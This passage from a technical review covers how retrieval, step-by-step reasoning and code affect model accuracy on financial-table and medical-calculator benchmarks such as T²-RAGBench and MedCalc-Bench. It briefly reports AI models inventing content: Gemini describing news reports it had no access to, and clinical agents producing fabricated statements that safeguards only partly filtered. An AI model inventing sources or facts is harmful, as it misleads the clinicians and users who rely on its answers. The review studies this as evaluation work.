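Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach (2026), in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG*, ran newer models on the same questions. GPT-5.4 scored 34.6% with five retrieved documents and 40.3% with the correct one. GPT-4.1-mini scored 28.2% and 35.0%. GPT-5.4 is unlikely to be so much worse than Llama 3.3 at reading a financial table. A likely reason for the low scores is the prompt, which asked for just the number and also let the models reply that the question was unanswerable. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

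Their results on search are more informative. Keyword search put the correct document in the top five for 64.4% of questions, embedding search for 58.7%, and the two combined for 69.5%. Adding a model to reorder the top 50 candidates raised the combined figure to 81.6%. Keyword search probably does well because company names, years and accounting terms appear word for word in the reports. In a sample of 100 failures of the combined search, the most common reason was that the answer was in a table (73 cases). A row labeled "net income" and a column labeled "2019" don't look much like a sentence asking for net income in 2019.

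### Wrong rows, years, scales, units and digits

One question in T²-RAGBench asks for Union Pacific's free cash flow in 2009. The report gives it as $515 million, in a table with columns for 2009, 2008 and 2007 and amounts in millions of dollars. A model with this table in front of it could go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Possible answer | Would the benchmark count it as right? |
|---|---|---|
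| Wrong row (cash from operations) | $3,234 million | No |
| Wrong year (2008) | $825 million | No |
| Wrong scale (missing "millions") | $515 | Yes |
| Wrong unit (another currency) | €515 million | Yes |
| Miscopied digits | $551 million | No |

The benchmark accepts the missing "millions" because its scoring ignores powers of ten. If *e* is the model's answer, *t* is the true value and *k* is log₁₀(*e*/*t*) rounded to the nearest whole number, the answer counts as right when:

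|(*e*/*t*) × 10⁻ᵏ − 1| < 0.01

For an answer of $515, *e*/*t* is one millionth, *k* is −6, and the left side is zero. The scoring also ignores minus signs, so it would accept a profit in place of an equal loss. It treats any two values below 0.01 as a match, and the prompt asks for percentages as decimals, so 0.2% would count as right when the true answer is 0.9%. The scores above therefore come from a lenient method and don't measure how often models get the scale wrong.

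Strich and colleagues sorted by hand 1,583 errors that Llama made when given the correct document. Most were arithmetic mistakes, values taken from the wrong row or column, or unnecessary calculations when the report already stated the answer. In one case, the model subtracted 176,675 from 196,545 and got 19,670 instead of 19,870. About another 6% came from rewording the original questions, and in nearly 90% of those the rewording had turned a plain value into a percentage. The researchers did not count wrong years separately, but in tables with a column for each year, using the wrong year means taking a value from the wrong column.

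The clearest rate for unit errors is still the 28% of answers in which Llama-3.1-8B gave a food's energy per 100 g as the total. Miscopying seems to be rarer, at least in larger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro copied about 99% of its figures correctly in the Data Commons study. In ClashEval, GPT-4o gave the right year 99.0% of the time when it had the unaltered page, but the right drug dose only 86.3% of the time. Copying "30 mg" is no harder than copying "1976", but drug pages often list different doses for different conditions and forms of the drug, so the model probably chose the wrong one.

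The text that the model receives may also contain errors, so a model could copy a figure exactly and still give the wrong answer. In one T²-RAGBench sample, a table of changes in Adobe's costs has the number 2014 in two cells where the original report evidently had a dash for no change. The character code for a long dash is 2014, and the columns add up to their stated totals only if those cells count as zero.

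### Extra and irrelevant documents

Retrieval systems usually supply several documents, in case the top one is wrong. Wu and colleagues tested the effect by adding four similar documents to each question. (The rates for one document differ slightly from those in the earlier table.)

| Model and measure | One document | Five documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, took the wrong answer when only its own was right | 58.2% | 38.3% |
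| GPT-4o, took the right answer when only the source was right | 90.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus, took the wrong answer when only its own was right | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus, took the right answer when only the source was right | 90.1% | 77.8% |

On balance, the extra documents helped GPT-4o but hurt Opus. When the main source was right, they lowered Opus's accuracy on drug doses from 82.7% to 71.9%, possibly because similar pages contain other doses that the model can confuse with the right one. As with the probability remedy, the benefit depends on how often the main source is wrong.

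Extra documents offer less protection if they also contain errors. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) corrupted up to three of the passages given to a small model instructed to answer only from the retrieved text. The share of answers that repeated the false information rose from 35.7% with one corrupted passage to 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. When all the passages were off-topic, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, even though it could answer the questions without retrieval. It scored higher with no passages than with correct ones, so even correct passages can lower accuracy on questions a model can already answer.

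Irrelevant text can also reduce accuracy when the model has no such instruction. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added an irrelevant passage to questions from a graduate economics exam, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models that can't reason, although the reasoning models started out much more accurate (66.5% against 44.3%). *Thinking in a Crowd* similarly found that Qwen still gained around 9 points from reasoning when given irrelevant information. Reasoning kept its usual advantage when the extra text was irrelevant, and lost most of it only when the text was misleading.

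## Reasoning and retrieval together

With NutriBench's combined prompts, the search for food records finished before the model began writing its reasoning steps, so the model could not search again if a portion weight was missing. Many newer systems let the model alternate between reasoning and searching.

*FaithMed* (2026) combines reasoning and retrieval in a prompt for medical calculations. The model reasons about which formula or reference value it needs, writes a search query and stops. The search tool returns results in the next turn, and the model either searches again or answers. The prompt also forbids inventing search results, which is sensible because Gemini 2.5 Flash once described news reports it had no access to.

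A fuller system also runs code and checks its draft. Each step can remove some errors and add others.

| Step | Can catch | Can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Plan what to look up | A missing item or an unstated weight | A wrong relationship between the quantities |
| Search | A misremembered value | A record for the wrong year, place or food |
| Read the results | A record that doesn't fit the question | A figure from the wrong row, or a false one |
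| Calculate in code | Slips in arithmetic | A program that runs but applies the wrong rule |
| Check the draft | Mismatched units, missing sources | The rejection of a correct answer |
| Search again | A gap that the check found | More cost and more irrelevant text |

Checks work best on visible errors. In Necula's test with Eurostat data, retries fixed programs that had failed to run, but hardly any of those that ran and returned a wrong figure.

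### Medical calculators as a test

Medical calculators suit this question because the formula, the patient's values and the arithmetic can each go wrong separately. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,047 questions about 55 calculators popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. Each comes with a patient note, averaging about 530 words. Thirty-six of the calculators use an equation, and 19 add up points for criteria such as age or a history of diabetes. Most equation answers count as correct if they are within 5% of the reference answer, but dates and point scores have to match exactly. Wang and colleagues took their 940 clinical calculations from this benchmark.

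One of the calculators is the Cockcroft–Gault equation, which estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, the equation is:

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, give the case of an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall and weighs 48 kg, with a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. The question asks for an adjusted weight if he is above his ideal weight. His ideal weight is 59.6 kg, so his actual weight applies:

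(140 − 87) × 48 / (72 × 1.4) = 2,544 / 100.8 = 25.2 mL/min

These are some ways a model could get it wrong:

| Possible error | Result | Within 5%? | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 0.85, the factor for women | 21.5 | No | Retrieve the formula |
| Uses the ideal weight | 31.3 | No | Retrieve the rule about weight |
| Takes a creatinine level of 1.1 from another visit | 32.1 | No | Read the note more carefully |
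| Enters the creatinine as 124 µmol/L without converting it | 0.29 | No | Check the units |
| Multiplies 53 by 48 and gets 2,454 | 24.3 | Yes | Run code |

The 5% margin can also hide a wrong formula. Wang and colleagues describe a patient with a measured sodium level of 127 mEq/L and a very high glucose level of 527 mg/dL. The formula corrects the sodium level by adding 0.024 for every mg/dL of glucose above 100:

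127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.2

When calculating sodium corrected for high glucose, the model used a coefficient of 0.016 instead of 0.024, did not subtract 100 from the glucose level, and got 135.4. The benchmark marked this correct because it accepted any answer from 130.4 to 144.1. Most of the corrected value is the measured sodium level, which the model only has to copy. A 5% margin on the total therefore allows a 67% error in the glucose correction, the only part the model has to calculate with the formula.

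### What happens when the model gets the formula

GPT-4 answered 20.8% of the MedCalc-Bench questions correctly when it gave only the answer and 37.9% when it wrote out steps. With steps and a worked example for the same calculator, it reached 50.9%. The example contains the formula or scoring rules, so providing it is much like using a retrieval system that always finds the right calculator.

The two gains came mostly from different types of question. On physical measurements, such as body mass index, step-by-step reasoning added 36.7 points and the example added only 6.3 more. On diagnosis scores, step-by-step reasoning added 8.3 points and the example added another 25.0. Khandekar and colleagues infer that GPT-4 already knew many of the formulas for physical measurements but not the rules for diagnosis. There were only 60 diagnosis questions, so 8.3 points is five answers, but the inference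 fits the rest of their results.

GPT-4 sorted the wrong answers by the first mistake in each and agreed with human judgment in 89% of the cases checked. The figures below are shares of all questions.

| First mistake | GPT-4, steps | GPT-4, steps and example | Llama 3 8B, steps | Llama 3 8B, steps and example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula or rules | 35% | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Wrong patient value | 19% | 13% | 11% | 17% |
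| Wrong arithmetic | 8% | 16% | 13% | 29% |

Arithmetic errors doubled when the models received an example, but this doesn't mean that the example made them worse at arithmetic. Only the first mistake in each answer counts, so a wrong formula hides any arithmetic mistake that follows it. When Llama had the right formula and values, it made an arithmetic mistake about 45% of the time without the example and 50% with it, so the example mostly exposed an existing weakness. For GPT-4 the rate rose from about 17% to 24%, perhaps because the formulas it had not known were also harder to calculate.

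Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, tested a simpler change with newer models. Adding the calculator's specification to the prompt, without a worked example, raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5% on a corrected version of the benchmark. The accuracy of its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a smaller sample. Both models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so more often, which would explain why it was much more accurate than GLM-4.7 without the specification.

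Some of this gain may come from showing the model which version of a formula the benchmark uses. The equation for estimating kidney function, for example, has a 2009 and a 2021 version, and a model can correctly recall one when the reference answer is based on the other. A hospital system would also need to know which version to use, so this is a real benefit of retrieval, but it isn't evidence that the model had forgotten the formula.

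Krohn-Grimberghe also found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's calculators. For instance, a misspelled variable name kept one score from ever counting points for liver disease. The patient values behind the reference answers can be wrong too. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) points out that GPT-4 extracted these values from the notes, although medical professionals then reviewed them.

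These faults limit how high a model can score. GPT-5.2-Thinking, with search and tools, solved 140 of the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V got wrong when given the specification and some added guidance. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 of the remaining 58 failures to faults in the benchmark and 29 to the model, and considers 10 ambiguous. GPT-5.2-Thinking's overall accuracy would be at least 94.7% if it also solved every question that GLM-4.6V got right, but nobody ran it on those questions.

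### Whether the gains add up

Wang and colleagues combined formula retrieval with Python code in a system called MedRaC. Finding the formula is much easier than finding an official statistic, because calculators have distinctive names. Even when they expanded the library from 55 to 785 formulas, the right one was always among the top two results.

They then removed one part at a time. They don't name the model in this test, but the full system's score matches that of GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy with written steps alone works out to 30.7%. Together, the results show what each part contributes:

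| | Written steps | Python code |
|---|---|---|
| No formula supplied | 30.7% | 25.6% |
| Formula retrieved | 53.1% | 64.7% |

Retrieval alone raised the score by 22.4 points, and code alone lowered it by 5.1. If these effects were additive, the combination would have scored 48.0%, but it scored 64.7%. Code therefore helped only when the model also had the formula.

Part of the explanation is that every step has to be right, so the chances multiply. Suppose a model has the right formula 50% of the time, the right patient values 80% of the time and the right arithmetic 70% of the time. If these are independent, the results are:

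neither remedy: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 28%

retrieval raises the formula rate to 95%: 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 53%

code raises the arithmetic rate to 98%: 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 39%

both: 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 74%

Correcting the formula alone adds 25 points and using code alone adds 11, but doing both adds 46. Code therefore adds 21 points once the formula is right, almost twice what it adds alone.

This simple model can't explain why code alone lowered accuracy. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote code without a retrieved formula, it left out needed values more often than when it reasoned in ordinary steps (430 errors against 308), and it misread more of the values it did use. Writing a program may have made Llama attend less closely to the patient's note, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

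The size of the benefit from code is also uncertain because it depends on which model graded the steps. When MedRaC used written arithmetic, a DeepSeek grader accepted the calculation in 76.5% of the cases where the earlier steps were right, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4o-mini and 96.4% for GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 graded most accurately, written arithmetic left very few errors for code to fix. The benefit of retrieving the formula is much better established, since Khandekar and Krohn-Grimberghe found it with different models and graders.

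Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor retrieval helps much with reading the patient note. With both methods, Llama made 170 formula errors and 74 arithmetic errors, in each case slightly fewer than with the better single method. But it misread patient values 237 times, compared with 213 with retrieval alone. As formula and arithmetic errors become less common, misread values make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

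### When the combination does worse

The combination helped with equations but often not with point scores. This table compares four ways of prompting GPT-4o in Wang and colleagues' tests.

| Method | Equations | Point scores |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 43.9% | 43.1% |
| Steps and three similar cases found by search | 56.9% | 26.0% |
| Steps and one worked example for the same calculator | 54.2% | 62.2% |
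| Retrieved formula and code | 64.4% | 51.0% |

On point scores, adding three retrieved cases to the step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to noisy examples, which seems likely because one example for the right calculator raised accuracy by 19 percentage points.

That worked example also beat the retrieved rules combined with a code interpreter. Adding up points is easy, so an interpreter can't improve it much. Deciding which points a patient gets is the hard part. If a note describes the abdomen as "diffusely distended", the model has to judge whether this means mild fluid build-up, which adds a point to one liver score. Unlike a bare list of rules, a worked example shows how someone made such judgments.

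Instructions to reason do not always help once the model has the formula. When Krohn-Grimberghe added explicit steps for extracting values and calculating, GLM-4.6V got six more questions right out of 1,100, and GLM-4.7 got four fewer right out of 275. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The instructions may have made little difference because the models were already working in steps.

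In NutriBench, adding retrieved food records to chain-of-thought prompting made GPT-4o-mini less accurate. The records often didn't match the portion in the question, whereas a medical calculator's formula applies to every patient who needs that calculation. Combining the two methods therefore seems to work best when the retrieved material is exactly what is needed for the next reasoning step.

### Turning a formula into a tested program

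A model that writes new code for every patient can make a new mistake each time. Zhong and colleagues instead had GPT-5.5 write one program per calculator, using rules retrieved from medical websites. The system ran each program on eight examples with known answers and returned any errors to GPT-5.5, which could revise the program up to four times. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then read each patient's note and filled in a fixed list of values for the program.

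They tested this system and several simpler ones on 1,100 questions.

| What the system used | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, answer only | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, steps | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, one worked example | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to answer without programs | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-8B reading the notes for GPT-5.5's programs | 83.7% |
| The same, with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned to read the notes | 86.7% |

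Most of the improvement over the fine-tuned model came from the programs, and further training in reading notes added only three points. Removing the list of required values and the examples from the reading prompt lowered the score by 7.6 points.

GPT-5.5 still benefited from outside information. Programs it wrote from memory and did not test gave the right answer 74.5% of the time, even with the correct patient values. With retrieval and testing, accuracy rose to 94.9%. Zhong and colleagues did not measure the effects of retrieval and testing separately. The eight examples also came from the benchmark's training data, so GPT-5.5 could use them to learn the benchmark's rounding and answer formats as well as to find medical errors.

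Retrieval may matter less for other recent models. Zhong and colleagues cite a score of 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a Python interpreter and don't mention formula retrieval. If the model retrieved none, it must have recalled most of the formulas correctly. A direct test would give the same model the same questions with and without the formulas.

Of the 146 wrong answers from the full system, 80 involved a misread value and 66 came from the program or the format of its output. In one case, the note mentioned that a patient was taking atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Qwen3-8B did not infer that the patient had high cholesterol, so the program returned a heart risk score of 4 instead of 5.

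In another case, the program had to convert a dose of hydrocortisone into dexamethasone. It first checked whether the drug's name contained "cortisone", which "hydrocortisone" does, so it used the conversion for cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. The program would repeat this mistake for every patient taking oral hydrocortisone, but a programmer who found it could correct it for all of them at once. That isn't possible when a model recalls the conversion afresh each time.

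Programs that people have written and checked avoid some of this risk. *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations* (Goodell et al., 2025) compared retrieval, a code interpreter and ready-made calculators in 10,000 trials. The calculators reduced wrong answers from 64% to 4.8% for GPT-based models and from 88% to 16% for Llama-based ones. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, the calculators did better than either retrieval or code interpretation alone.

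However, ready-made calculators exist only for some tasks. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote over 2,000 calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. A sample of 100 passed 91.6% of their tests. This approach covers many tasks with little human work, but the calculators make too many errors for a doctor to use their results unchecked.

In all of these tests, the calculator is named or easy to find, and the patient's information is in a single note. But clinicians often have to gather values from several records and decide which calculator applies, as *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) points out. Accuracy could be considerably lower in that setting, because both tasks come before the formula and add chances for error.

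### Financial and web research

In the financial test by Nolasque and colleagues, the system that planned and checked its work used the same model and search tool as the single-attempt system. It first outperformed the single-attempt system at a budget equivalent to 1,500 output tokens, answering 24.0% of questions correctly compared with 20.6%.

At that budget, the system could write only one draft and couldn't revise it after a check, so the gain probably came from planning the search. Planning also seems to have done some harm. The planned search led to right answers on 78 questions that the single attempt got wrong, but to wrong answers on 44 that the single attempt got right. Some of these changes may be random, because the model's answers vary between attempts.

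The lead stayed at three to five points even with higher limits of up to nine drafts and five repairs. A draft can pass every check on its arithmetic, units, period and source and still use the wrong line of a table, a common kind of mistake in T²-RAGBench.

Extra evidence helped much more than planning and checking did. When the single-attempt system's budget rose from 1,000 to 42,000 tokens, it could read up to 18 search results instead of 2, and its accuracy more than doubled without any checking.

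Developers of the newest models publish high scores for web research, but these scores don't show how much search contributes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, compared with 90.4% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal data science tasks, Astra scored 40.9% and Sol scored 30.5%. Finding information therefore seems closer to solved than working with data, although the tests may differ in many other ways. OpenAI gives no BrowseComp score with search turned off.

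Closed-book scores can fill this gap only if they come from the same questions. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Search might correct those wrong answers, or it might mainly help with questions the model would have declined. Finding out would require testing one model with search on and off.

T²-RAGBench comes close to such a test for financial figures. In it, retrieval raised the accuracy of both Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B from about 5% to about 41%.

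### The cost of combining them

A system that plans, searches and checks needs enough tokens to finish, and 1,000 were too few for the planning system of Nolasque and colleagues. Larger budgets are still cheap. At the price of GPT-5.4 mini, a budget of 1,500 output tokens costs less than a cent per question, and the largest budget, 42,000, costs about 19 cents.

Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, found that clinical agents working through many steps performed modestly better than models answering directly, but used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long. Safeguards filtered out 89.9% of the agents' fabricated statements, but such statements were still common.

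Reusing programs greatly reduces the computation needed to combine reasoning and retrieval. GPT-5.5 used 147 calls and about 599,000 tokens to write and test the 55 medical programs. That is about 545 tokens for each of the 1,100 test questions, and the average falls with every further patient. Once the programs existed, answering took an average of 2.6 seconds per question on two graphics cards, the same as with programs that GPT-5.5 had written from memory, so retrieval and testing added no delay for the user. The saving depends on many people needing the same calculation, because a question that someone asks only once would still require the full search and a new program.
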